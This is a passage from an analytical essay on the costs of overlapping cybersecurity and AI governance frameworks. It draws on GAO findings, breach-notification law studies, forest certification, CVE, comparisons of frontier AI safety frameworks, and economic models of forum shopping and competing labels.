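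The best-known figure comes from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, which wrote that "many" of the sector's chief information security officers reported spending 30 to upwards of 50 percent of their time on regulatory compliance. This is the council's summary of what some of its members say, and finance is one of the most heavily regulated parts of the economy. The *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) repeats the figure. It was published by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which received 86 responses to its request for public comments, including the council's, and notes that the document does not represent the office's views.

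The headline figure also covers all compliance, including work that a careful firm would do anyway. If a security chief spends 40% of the week on compliance and half of that repeats something already done, removing all the duplication would free a fifth of the week. That would be a worthwhile saving, but only half of what the headline figure suggests.

The people who supplied these figures bear the cost of the rules and would gain from fewer or lighter rules. Many of the respondents to the White House office were membership organisations. One, the wireless industry's trade association, urged Congress in its response to consider overriding state cybersecurity rules. CU Times (2026) reports that the September 2025 panel included a director of America's Credit Unions, another trade association. GAO promised panellists confidentiality, which encourages people to speak freely but makes their claims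 hard to check.

Still, firms know better than anyone how their staff spend their time, and they didn't all ask for weaker rules. The Aerospace Industries Association told the White House office that a minimum level of security was necessary and that it wanted simpler rules that didn't reduce protection. A few of GAO's panellists said that before federal regulation it had been hard to get executives to invest in cybersecurity. People who only wanted to get rid of the rules would have had little reason to mention this. It is reasonable to believe that duplication takes up a lot of time in some sectors, but the percentages are too loosely sourced to apply to firms in general.

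### Whether the burden leads to breaches

A key finding of the White House office is that a lack of harmonization "harms cybersecurity outcomes". The office bases this on many respondents' statements that compliance spending had drawn resources away from security. Neither the office nor GAO compared breaches at firms with more overlapping rules to breaches at firms with fewer. The hospital studies by Angst, Kwon, Johnson and their colleagues did not make this comparison either, but examined technology, investment and certification. No published study appears to link the burden of overlapping rules to more breaches.

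Duplicate requirements can cause a breach only if they take staff time from security work that would have prevented it. A firm that hires extra compliance staff doesn't lose that time. Industry testimony supports the claim that duplication takes time from security work, but nobody has tested whether the postponed work would have prevented breaches.

Researchers could wait for a regulator to drop a duplicate report, then compare the firms that no longer had to file it with similar firms that still did. They could track how quickly each group installed security patches as well as how many breaches it had. Patching is one of the measures that Woods and Seymour found most effective, and delays would show up long before there were enough breaches to compare. This would be better than comparing sectors, which would be misleading. Banks, for example, face many regulations, but they also attract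 more criminals than most firms do and have larger security budgets.

### What AI crosswalks save

AI has no comparable official record, so researchers have tried to calculate the overlap from the frameworks themselves. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) does this for AI in transport systems, such as software that detects pedestrians at junctions. It breaks ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act's high-risk requirements into 154 obligations and merges these into 12 controls. Two obligations could be merged if they concerned the same thing, such as a dataset, and called for the same action. If one was stricter, the merged control uses that one, and if neither fully covered the other, it includes both.

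Merging 154 obligations into 12 controls is a cut of 92%, but the workload would fall by much less. When the researchers merged obligations only within each framework, which removes no overlap between frameworks, the number already fell to 36. Most of the reduction therefore comes from grouping several obligations under a broader heading, and an organisation still has to meet each one. The final number also depends on the merging rule. A looser rule produced eight controls, and the two versions were indistinguishable on most of the study's measures.

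The number of documents required is a better guide to the work involved. The researchers estimated that an organisation would need 37 documents to follow the three frameworks separately but 20 with a combined set, which is 46% fewer. If every document took equally long and the frameworks were the same size, that reduction would correspond to an overlap of about 69% in the cost model. Across four imagined transport systems, the reduction ranged from 25% for a rural junction with two AI components, where 16 documents became 12, to 50%.

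These results depend on the researchers' judgement of what separate compliance would involve. Starting from 33 documents instead of 37 would reduce the saving to 39%, and starting from 41 would raise it to 51%. The researchers invented all four transport systems, and no practitioners have tested the method. They also haven't measured how long it takes to update the crosswalk when a framework changes, so m is unknown. It could be large, since the EU changed its deadlines in 2026 and NIST is revising its framework. Dhiman, whose crosswalk covers the same three frameworks, also leaves measuring the saved work to future research.

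Merging requirements removes repetition, but it can also hide duties. Butt and colleagues left out eight of the AI Act's roughly 45 high-risk obligations because they involve outside assessors, market authorities or official product markings. They also left out ten of NIST's 72 items, including some on consulting the people a system affects. These omissions make sense in a tool for engineers, and the researchers list them. But a manager who saw only the 12 controls might think there was nothing else to do.

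The 12 controls can also obscure detail. For the one called "System Documentation", ISO/IEC 42001 requires documentation in general terms, while the AI Act lists what it must contain, including training methods, datasets and evaluation procedures. Butt and colleagues say that the Act's list should be the minimum, but someone who reads only the control's name could produce a document that satisfies an ISO auditor and does not comply with the Act.

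Other crosswalks are looser. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) matches its controls to the AI Act and the NIST framework by purpose "rather than article-by-article compliance". A table like this helps a team see which topics it has covered, but it doesn't show that the team's evidence would satisfy anyone who checked it. Dhiman adds that the actual links are often many-to-many, which a table of one-to-one matches can't show.

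In the cost model, false matches make the overlap look larger than it is. If a crosswalk shows an overlap of 80% among the five frameworks when the real figure is 50%, the organisation sets aside 180 hours for work that takes 300. If nobody notices, the organisation will believe it has met requirements that would take another 120 hours to meet.

### Whether AI tools remove the burden

In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) argue that AI can now take over much of this work. They call the cost of badly coordinated rules a "harmonization tax" and expect AI to reduce it most where rules are duplicative or burdensome. They still want smarter regulations but think harmonizing them matters less than ever. They also think most of the benefits don't require the most advanced AI agents.

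The cost model supports their point about duplication. If AI cut the work for each framework from 100 hours to 20, five separate frameworks would take 100 hours, and mapping could save at most 64 hours instead of 320. AI could also help make and update the map. The industry figures date from 2023 and 2025, so they probably overstate how long it takes to fill in forms with current tools.

But much of the work is establishing the facts, and somebody has to check the drafts and take responsibility for them. In the first hour of an attack, a security team may not know which systems the attacker has reached. AI can turn one account of the attack into seven reports in seven formats, but any error in the account will appear in all seven. AI can also point out that two rules contradict each other, but it can't help a company obey both.

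Paperwork that is easy to produce also makes it easier for companies to adopt a framework in name only. A company could generate a convincing description of a testing programme that barely exists. When writing such a document took weeks, having one was at least weak evidence that somebody had thought about the subject. Regulators will have to rely more on test results, logs and inspections, which are harder to fake but take more effort to examine.

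GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that AI makes defenders' teams more efficient but also lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Security specialists' time may therefore be more valuable than before, making any remaining duplicate work a greater loss.

### Whose time is scarce

Another reply to complaints about duplication is that large AI developers can afford it. This is true of much of the writing and filing, for which they can hire lawyers and compliance staff. California, New York and Illinois also let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

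The reply doesn't apply to the thousands of smaller organisations that follow general AI frameworks, such as a clinic that buys an AI system and can't call on the developer's legal department. GAO's panellists said that small organisations generally face the same cybersecurity rules as large ones, often without compliance staff, and may not know which rules apply to them. Large organisations have more staff but often face additional rules from abroad.

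Judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes rare expertise, and even a rich developer can't train more evaluators to do it in the month before a release. Suppose ten evaluators have four weeks to test a new model. If four authorities each want a separate explanation that takes two person-weeks to prepare, the evaluators lose eight of their 40 person-weeks, or a fifth of their testing time. The company could avoid this by delaying the release, or by having other staff write the explanations and the evaluators only check them. There seem to be no published figures on how evaluators divide their time, so it is unclear how often this happens.

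Regulators also have limited time to read what companies file. The 48 regulations on incident reports in GAO's July 2026 count came from 27 agencies. If several firms suffer the same kind of attack and report it to different agencies in different formats, nobody may notice the pattern. AI can help officials sort and summarise reports, but judging whether a developer's safety case is sound takes technical skill. The World Internet Conference found technical evaluation to be a weak point in most of the countries it assessed. Asking developers for more reports will do little good in a country where few officials can evaluate them.

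Senior managers' attention may be the hardest resource to expand, because a company can't hire a second chief executive to decide whether a model is safe to release. Panellists at GAO's 2025 panels said that senior leaders and other key staff had to split their time during an incident between resolving it and reporting it. The panellists who mentioned reluctant executives also made clear that rules can win managers' attention. The first framework to cover a risk may put it on the board's agenda, but a fifth that covers the same risk is unlikely to add much and still takes up meeting time.

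The effect on safety therefore depends on who does the extra work and when. Ten hours of duplicate forms do little harm if a compliance officer fills them in during a quiet month, but far more if the person directing the response to an attack has to fill them in on the first day.

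## How a variety of frameworks can speed learning

Extra frameworks take up an organisation's time when it has to follow several at once, but the industry can learn from variety even if each organisation follows only one. If twelve developers each follow a different framework, the industry tries twelve methods and no developer has to file the same report twice.

An industry learns from a variety of methods only if the methods really differ, someone compares their results, and organisations then adopt the ones that worked. Suppose three banks look for ways their chatbots might leak customers' data. One runs automated tests, another hires people to attack the chatbot, and the third pays outsiders for each leak they find. If someone compares the leaks each method missed once a year has passed, all three banks can switch to the best method. If each bank keeps its results to itself, they learn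 almost nothing from each other.

### What each extra framework adds

Suppose nobody knows in advance how good a framework will be, and its quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). A single framework then has an expected quality of 0.5. If organisations try n independent frameworks and everyone adopts the best, the expected quality is n/(n + 1). The best framework falls below x only if all n do, which has probability xⁿ, so it exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. Integrating that from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

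A second framework raises the expected quality of the best one from 0.50 to 0.67, while a sixth raises it only from 0.83 to 0.86. The nth framework adds 1/[n(n + 1)], so the second adds seven times as much as the sixth.

This gain depends entirely on being able to pick the best framework. If nobody can tell good frameworks from bad ones, people choose at random and the expected quality stays at 0.5, however many there are. Real comparisons fall between these extremes. If a comparison finds the best of n frameworks with probability q and otherwise leaves people to choose at random, the expected quality is qn/(n + 1) + (1 − q)/2. Six frameworks with a comparison that works 30% of the time give 0.61, less than the 0.67 from two frameworks and a reliable comparison. An AI safety funder might therefore do more good by funding comparisons of existing frameworks than by funding a seventh.

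Copies don't help either. If five of six frameworks are copies of each other, organisations have really tried only two.

The example also leaves out what happens during the trial, when somebody is using the worst framework. That framework's expected quality is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.33 with two frameworks and 0.08 with twelve. A weak framework may be acceptable for a harm such as wrongly refused loans, since the bank can compensate people and change its method. It is much harder to accept for biological weapons, because an attacker can look for the developer with the weakest safeguards. A common minimum standard could rule out the worst frameworks and let developers vary above it, provided regulators can recognise a bad framework.

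### Experimentalist governance

In *Learning from Difference* (2008), a study of how the EU makes rules, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin set out a theory of government based on learning from variety, which they call experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies agree on a broad goal and on how to measure progress toward it, and the local bodies then choose their own methods. In return, they report their results for their peers to question. Everyone then revises the goal, the measures and the methods based on the results. Under EU water law, for example, member states share the goal of getting rivers and lakes into good condition, but each plans for its own river basins and reports on their condition.

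The theory is meant for problems where nobody knows the best method in advance and no single body can impose one. Frontier AI fits that description well. The theory's weak point is reporting, because a body with bad results has a reason to hide them. Sabel and Zeitlin's solution is a "penalty default", a fallback rule so unattractive that everyone prefers to cooperate.

Frontier developers are already free to choose their methods, and they revise their frameworks often. But they lack agreed measures that would let anyone compare results across developers.

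### Why separate experiments can teach others little

Even with good measures, jurisdictions may not choose experiments that are useful to their neighbours. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" for the country. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) uses a mathematical model to show how states can fail to choose experiments that are useful to each other.

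In the model, two jurisdictions want somewhat different policies. One might, for instance, prefer stricter AI testing. Each picks a policy and decides whether to experiment with it at a cost k. An experiment succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1. After both see the results, each can keep its own policy or adopt the other's. Either way, it loses more the further its final policy is from its ideal one.

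However, each jurisdiction would like to wait and copy its neighbour. If both policies are identical, an experiment benefits the jurisdiction that runs it only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens with probability p(1 − p). Suppose the probability of success, p, is 1/3 and the cost of an experiment, k, is 1/4. A jurisdiction on its own would experiment, because 1/3 is more than 1/4. If its neighbour is already testing the same policy, it would not, because the benefit falls to 2/9, which is less than 1/4.

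A jurisdiction can stop its neighbour from waiting by choosing a policy the neighbour would dislike copying. The two therefore move apart, although they would do best jointly by moving closer together. The effect can be large. For example, take the formulas in Callander and Harstad's 2013 working paper, with the same p and k, a loss equal to the square of the distance, and ideal policies 0.30 apart. The jurisdictions would jointly do best with policies 0.17 apart, but when each chooses for itself, their policies are 0.83 apart.

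Now suppose both jurisdictions know that a central government will later choose one policy for everyone. Each wants its own policy to be chosen and doesn't want to have to adopt a failed one from its neighbour, so it has more reason to experiment and less need to make its policy unattractive to the neighbour. The policies end up 0.56 apart, and each jurisdiction's expected payoff rises from 0.18 to 0.21, out of a possible 0.29. The gain comes from the prospect of harmonization, even though harmonization itself is wasteful in the model because it can force a jurisdiction to give up a successful policy for one it likes less.

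Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) summarised the solution as a "clumsy central government" that nudges states in the same direction. This sounds gentler than the model, in which the losing jurisdiction has no choice. With these numbers, staying separate is better than harmonizing once the ideal policies are more than about 0.35 apart. It is also better whenever experiments succeed at least half the time, or when there are at least 1/p jurisdictions, which in this case means three.

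Some of the model's assumptions fit AI. Experiments with AI rules probably fail more often than they succeed, and the US and the EU could be treated as two jurisdictions with different but related aims. But harmonization could help twelve developers only if each experiment had less than a one in twelve chance of success.

Other assumptions fit badly:

- Everyone in the model can see which experiments succeeded. With frontier safety frameworks, hardly anyone can. A central authority would then have to choose on other grounds, such as politics.
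- A failed experiment hurts only the jurisdiction that tried it. If a frontier model helps someone start an epidemic, the damage won't stop at a border.
- Experiments succeed or fail independently. Developers use similar tests, so one flaw in testing could undermine several frameworks at once.
- A jurisdiction must adopt a whole policy or none of it. A developer can copy a rival's testing schedule and ignore the rest.

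Developers' motives may also be different. A developer with costly safeguards would often like its rivals to copy them, since that would remove its disadvantage. But commercial secrecy can limit what others learn as effectively as a deliberately awkward policy. The model gives some support to harmonizing the rules of two similar jurisdictions after a trial period, but very little to putting a dozen developers on one framework.

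### Fifty breach laws and one database

US states have run something close to an experiment with breach-notification laws, which require organisations to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal data. California's law came first, in 2003. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one, and all 50 did by 2018. The laws share a core requirement but differ in who must be told, how quickly, and whether consumers can sue.

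States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare changes in reported identity theft in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues, which put the reduction at 5.7%, found that states with more identity theft didn't adopt the laws sooner. This makes the estimate more credible, since it suggests that the timing had little to do with how common identity theft was. It also suggests that legislators were copying each other rather than responding to evidence. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had looked for the laws' effects, and by then 45 states had a law. Even the first law, California's, passed partly by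 accident. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced it, attributed its passage to a spelling error and a page-three news story, among other things.

The draft found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used more years of data to examine individual provisions. For each state that added a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic" version from a weighted mix of states that lacked it but had followed a similar path until then. The estimated effect is the gap that opened afterwards between the real state and the synthetic one.

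| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notify affected people (the basic law) | −5.6% |
| Notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Set a time limit for notification | −9.3% |
| Cover encrypted data | −11.5% |
| Let consumers sue | −3.4% |
| Report even breaches the firm judges low-risk | +4.9% |

This table was possible only because state laws differ, but its estimates are less precise than they look. If a state adds two provisions at about the same time, it is hard to tell which one made the difference. Also, only a fraction of identity thefts are reported. Kesari notes that an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff found that time limits and encryption rules were associated with more identity theft, not less.

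Other researchers disagree about whether the laws work at all. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no systematic evidence that they reduced breaches. Breach counts are hard to interpret, partly because the laws make firms disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the count can rise even if security improves. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches for this reason.

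After twenty years, and with fifty jurisdictions to compare, researchers have learned something about which provisions help, but not enough to agree. They learned this much because the states' laws varied while the Federal Trade Commission collected identity theft reports in much the same way everywhere. The Commission's database is still uneven, because only about half the states' attorneys general and consumer agencies contribute to it directly.

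Researchers have also drawn opposite recommendations from the record. Vaaler and Greenwood suspect that inconsistent standards may explain the laws' poor results, and favour a national law. Kesari wants any federal law to set only a minimum standard, because overriding state laws would end the variation that showed which provisions worked. Kesari's argument is stronger if states adopt the better provisions, but so far they have been slow to do so.

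Customers don't seem to do the selecting either. One theory behind the laws is that shoppers will desert a firm that admits to a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this on Home Depot, a US retailer that lost 56 million card numbers to hackers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a branch of its main rival with 114 that were farther away, and found no sign that the stores near the rival lost more business. Their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 15%, but their estimate for customer visits rules out a fall of much more than 5%. The comparison wouldn't detect a loss that hit all the stores equally.

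### Competing forest certificates

Forest certification began after governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention in 1992, according to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007). Environmental groups turned instead to labels for wood from well-managed forests. They backed the Forest Stewardship Council, which soon had a US competitor in the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the timber industry's association founded.

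Christine Overdevest (2010), in *Comparing forest certification schemes*, argued that this competition raised standards because campaigners and others kept publishing side-by-side comparisons. Once buyers could see where the industry's programme fell short, its managers had a reason to close the gap. The comparison step worked as Sabel and Zeitlin would hope, without a government in charge.

Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, found that researchers often disagreed about such cases because they meant different things by strictness. A programme can cover more topics, give more specific instructions or demand better performance, and it may do one without the others. Judge-Lord and colleagues found that the two US programmes had both become more prescriptive, but that the gap between them had grown. The activist-backed programme's new requirements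 were also more likely to cost firms money, while many of the industry programme's additions may have benefited firms.

The industry programme therefore seems to have learned selectively, adopting the changes that cost its members least. Both studies compare programmes rather than forests, so neither shows how much anyone learned about forestry. A programme can add requirements on protecting streams without anyone checking whether the water is cleaner.

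### Giving every flaw one name

Comparison is easier when everyone uses the same names. In the 1990s, companies that sold scanners for finding software flaws each had their own names for the flaws. A customer with two scanners couldn't easily tell whether they had found the same ten flaws or twenty different ones. In 1999, MITRE launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw a number. Heartbleed, a flaw found in widely used encryption software in 2014, is CVE-2014-0160 across scanners, warnings and security updates.

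CVE, a system for numbering publicly known software flaws, made different companies' findings comparable. It doesn't prescribe how to find flaws or which to fix first, so companies could still compete on both. It also let researchers match records of attacks to records of flaws and estimate what share of flaws attackers ever exploit. Hundreds of organisations now assign the numbers under shared rules, so no single office has to examine every flaw.

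The programme still depended on one funder. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its US government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. At the last minute, the government extended the contract for eleven months. The existing list would have survived a lapse, because anyone can copy it, but the supply of new numbers could have slowed or stopped. Within about a month, members of CVE's board announced an independent foundation to take over the programme, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database.

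A second database is useful as a backup if it uses the same numbers as the first. If every region started its own numbering, security teams would have to match names by hand again. For shared measurements and names, it makes sense to have several funders and operators but one scheme. The argument for trying many things at once applies instead to the methods that people are measuring.

AI has several public collections of incidents but no naming scheme as widely used as CVE. Such a scheme would be harder to build for AI than for ordinary software, where a flaw sits in particular lines of code and a patch removes it. If two teams each persuade a chatbot to give dangerous advice, they may have found the same weakness or two different ones, and the developer's next update may change which is true.

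### How developers' frameworks came to resemble each other

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies committed to publishing a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that existed in December 2025.

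| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a released model | 12 |
| Accountability, such as outside or board oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
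| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The elements that all 12 share are among the easiest to promise. Fewer frameworks commit the developer to stop building a model, or to test it hard enough to find its full capabilities. These counts only record whether an element is present, so a vague sentence and a detailed procedure count the same. METR also proposed the idea behind these documents, so agreement on its list may partly reflect how widely its proposal spread.

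Some of the borrowing is visible in the wording. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Several developers set a biological threshold at the point where a model could help someone with only basic scientific training. The frameworks look like one method, but their details differ enough that a result under one doesn't carry over to another. OpenAI's threshold concerns helping such a person create a known threat, while Anthropic's concerns helping them create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it. A model that helped with production but not deployment could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI also measures the help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI.

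International standards add more substantial variety. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a study led from Oxford, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with general risk-management standards and specialised ones, such as the standard for medical devices. They found that the company frameworks and the standards each had something the other lacked.

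Developers' frameworks list particular dangers and the test results that should trigger more testing or stronger safeguards. Some also provide for reporting serious incidents and for outsiders to test the model. General risk standards rarely cover these, partly because they weren't written with frontier AI in mind and partly because they take years to revise. But the standards require an organisation to define what it means by risk, justify the level it will accept, and connect its test results to the likelihood and severity of harm, which developers seldom do in public. Ziosi and colleagues found Anthropic among the clearest about where its levels came from; it explained that it had loosely modelled them on US biosafety levels for laboratories.

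They contrast this with aviation, where regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A number like that would make frameworks far easier to compare. But aviation has decades of data on flights and accidents. A frontier developer that announced a one in a million chance of catastrophe today would mostly be guessing, and the precise figure could make people trust the guess too much. It would be more realistic to ask developers to explain why they chose a threshold and what result would make them change it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend such explanations, whether or not the thresholds are numerical.

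### Evidence or imitation

Evidence of what worked is unlikely to be the main reason developers adopted similar frameworks. Capability thresholds spread through the industry within about two years, before anyone had data on whether they prevented harm. Breach laws similarly reached 45 states before anyone had measured their effect.

Frameworks could also converge without learning or imitation, because developers face similar dangers, take advice from the same outside experts and made the same promises in Seoul. Legal requirements are now another reason. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, and California requires large developers to describe how they set and assess thresholds. US states have also borrowed from each other's AI laws. A developer that adds thresholds in 2026 may be doing so only to comply with the law.

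A company writing its first framework will probably do better by copying Anthropic or OpenAI than by starting from nothing. But when companies copy each other, the industry tries fewer approaches than it appears to. If the 12 frameworks are based on three independent designs, the expected quality of the best one in the earlier example is 0.75, not 0.92.

Researchers could tell learning from imitation by checking whether evidence for a change was published before other developers adopted it. Suppose one developer starts testing its models twice as often, and five others do the same within a year. The others were probably learning if the first developer had published results showing that its old schedule missed dangerous abilities in three models out of ten, and copying if it had published only the new schedule. Developers that learn from evidence should also drop popular measures that turn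 out not to work, while imitators would tend to keep them until a leading company drops them.

Learning from a variety of frameworks would require dated versions of each one, with reasons for every change, and incident records to help show whether frameworks reduce harm. The records would need to cover false alarms too, because nobody could tell from a list of disasters that a badly placed threshold was triggering expensive safeguards for harmless models. Each record should also include the version of the framework that applied at the time. Otherwise researchers could blame a rule for a failure that happened before the developer adopted it.

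An independent group could compare the frameworks without waiting for an incident, by applying all 12 to the same model and test results. If 11 require the same safeguards, the frameworks vary less than their number suggests. If they split evenly, developers would have a specific disagreement to investigate, and researchers could test whether the extra safeguards make the model harder to misuse. The group would need access to unpublished results and would have to interpret some vague thresholds. But if two careful readers can't agree on whether the model has crossed a threshold, its developer can learn before release that the threshold is unclear.

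## How a choice of frameworks affects their strictness

A certificate won't do much for a company if buyers know it is easy to get, so a company that can choose among several frameworks has a reason to avoid the easiest. The usual case against forum shopping leaves this out. The worry there is that companies will choose the easiest framework, which would give certifiers that want their business a reason to relax their standards.

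### Why a weak product can need a strict certifier

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, worked out when sellers prefer lenient certifiers and when they prefer strict ones. In the model, a seller picks a certifier, which examines the product and approves or rejects it, and buyers then decide whether to adopt it. Some certifiers care mainly about buyers, while others sympathise with sellers. A strict certifier is riskier for the seller because it is less likely to approve the product, but its approval is more persuasive to buyers.

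Suppose buyers adopt a product only if its visible appeal plus its expected hidden quality is at least 1. Nobody knows the hidden quality in advance, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a certifier approves every product whose hidden quality is above a cutoff k, and buyers know k, they expect an approved product to have a hidden quality of (1 + k)/2.

A product with a visible appeal of 0.4 needs an expected hidden quality of 0.6. A certifier with a cutoff of 0.2 is strict enough, and the product has an 80% chance of passing. A product with an appeal of 0.2 needs an expected quality of 0.8, which takes a cutoff of 0.6, so its chance of passing is 40%. Each seller wants the most lenient certifier that buyers will still believe, which for the less appealing product is a fairly strict one.

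The weaker seller can also attract buyers with a concession, such as a lower price. If the concession is worth 0.1 to buyers, a cutoff of 0.4 is enough to attract them and the chance of passing rises to 60%, though the seller earns less on each sale.

By this reasoning, hospitals might buy a medical chatbot from an unknown company only after a demanding audit, while a light audit could be enough to persuade them to buy from a famous competitor. A lenient certifier's clients would then be the companies with the best reputations, which don't necessarily have the safest products.

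*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) compared these predictions with the rules of 59 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. Companies that own a technology can choose which body to take it to, and the body may ask them for concessions, such as free use of their patents. As the model predicts, bodies that were friendlier to technology owners asked for fewer concessions. The pattern was clearer in fields where many bodies competed.

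This is modest support. The sample came from following up existing lists, and could include only bodies that had survived. The rules studied were about patents, so the results don't show whether competition makes safety requirements stricter or laxer.

### When choice does lead to lax rules

In the model, sceptical buyers stop sellers from choosing the easiest certifier. A law can remove that check. Suppose the law requires every hospital chatbot to have a certificate and accepts one from any recognised certifier. The seller then needs a certificate whether or not it persuades buyers, so a well-known company has good reason to pick the certifier most likely to approve its product. Companies that sell security products face a similar temptation when they choose a testing laboratory under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme.

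Buyers may also care too little about the harm. A hospital wants a chatbot that gives its patients good advice, but a company that subscribes to a frontier model gains almost nothing from safeguards against biological weapons. Lerner and Tirole found that regulation can't improve on a seller's choice of certifier when a proposal is mildly attractive to users. That result is hard to apply to frontier AI because their economic model leaves out bystanders who could be hurt by a product they never chose.

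The range of certifiers also affects concessions. If the only certifier has a cutoff of 0.2, the weaker product in the example can't get a certificate that buyers will believe, and its seller must offer a concession worth 0.2 instead. Chiao and colleagues show that with few certifiers, the link between friendliness and concessions can reverse. A friendly body may have to demand large concessions so that buyers will believe in the weak products it attracts, while a strict one may ask for little to avoid driving away the strong ones.

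Sellers can also try again after a rejection. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies why certifiers often keep the names of failed applicants secret, which lets sellers move to an easier certifier without revealing the rejection. Suppose everyone applies first to a certifier with a cutoff of 0.6, and only those who fail apply to one with a cutoff of 0.2. The easier certificate then goes only to products with a hidden quality between 0.2 and 0.6. Buyers who realise this will expect a quality of 0.4 rather than 0.6, and the certificate will no longer be enough for the product with an appeal of 0.4. Buyers who don't realise it will trust the product too much.

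### Labels that buyers can't tell apart

The discussion so far has assumed that buyers know how strict each certifier is. In *Label Confusion*, Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) studied what happens when buyers don't know this, with environmental labels in mind. One website listed 363 such labels, most from non-governmental organisations and the rest from industry groups, governments and firms.

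A buyer who sees an unfamiliar label can conclude either that the product is good or that the label is easy to get. If the company has a bad reputation, the buyer will lean towards the second conclusion. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would have him as a member. Because of this effect, labels help least when a company has improved but still has a bad reputation.

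Suppose that a product's quality and a label's standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a label, buyers expect a quality of 0.5. If they know the label's standard, they expect a labelled product to have a quality of 0.75, averaged over all possible standards. If they don't, they expect 0.67. Compared with having no label, a label with a known standard halves the average squared error in buyers' estimates, while one with an unknown standard cuts it by a third.

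More labels make this worse. Imagine several labels with different standards, and companies that each display the toughest one they can get. Any company that meets the easiest standard will have some label to show. Buyers can't tell which label is which, so all they learn from seeing one is that the company met the easiest standard. In the example above, with n labels, the expected quality of a labelled product is

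(n + 3) / [2(n + 2)]

This gives 0.67 for one label, 0.58 for four and 0.54 for ten. As the number of labels grows, the figure approaches 0.5, which is what buyers would expect if no labels existed. Companies may still feel they have to pay for a label, because buyers would suspect a company without one of being very bad.

If buyers know every standard, they learn more from ten labels than from one, because ten labels divide products into finer groups. More labels do harm only when buyers can't rank them. Harbaugh and colleagues think this is truer of shoppers than of firms buying materials from other firms, since a firm has more reason to look up what a label means. A hospital's purchasing department could find out what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but most people who use a chatbot at home will never look it up.

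A public ranking would help, and so would a single label that buyers expect every good company to have. Harbaugh and colleagues show that buyers can learn more from such a label, even if nobody knows whether it is the toughest, because buyers can assume that a company without it tried and failed to get it.

### When an easier label draws companies away

A label that is easy to earn can do damage even if buyers understand it perfectly. In *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), Fischer and Lyon modelled an activist group and an industry association that each offer one label. The activists try to maximize environmental improvement, while the association tries to maximize its members' profits. Under fairly general assumptions, the activists set the stricter standard when each group has the market to itself.

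Suppose a unit of environmental improvement costs three companies $2, $5 and $8 respectively. The activists' label requires ten units and lets a company charge $60 more for its product. The $2 company makes $40 from joining and the $5 company makes $10, but the $8 company would lose $20, so it stays out. The total improvement is 20 units.

Now the industry adds a label that requires four units and is worth $36. The $2 company keeps the strict label, because it would make only $28 from the easy one. The $5 company switches, because it makes $16 instead of $10. The $8 company takes the easy label and makes $4. All three companies now have a label, but the total improvement has fallen to 18 units.

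The second label doesn't necessarily do harm. If two companies, rather than one, had a cost of $8, the total would rise to 22 units. The result depends on how many companies switch from the strict label to the easy one and how many take the easy one when they would otherwise have none. The same test is reasonable for a simplified AI framework for small firms, which is useful if most of its users had no framework before and harmful if most of them gave up a stricter one.

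Competition can also raise standards. *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs*, another economic modeling paper, finds that activist groups compete by making their labels stricter when the number of groups is fixed, but that standards fall as new groups enter.

 

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

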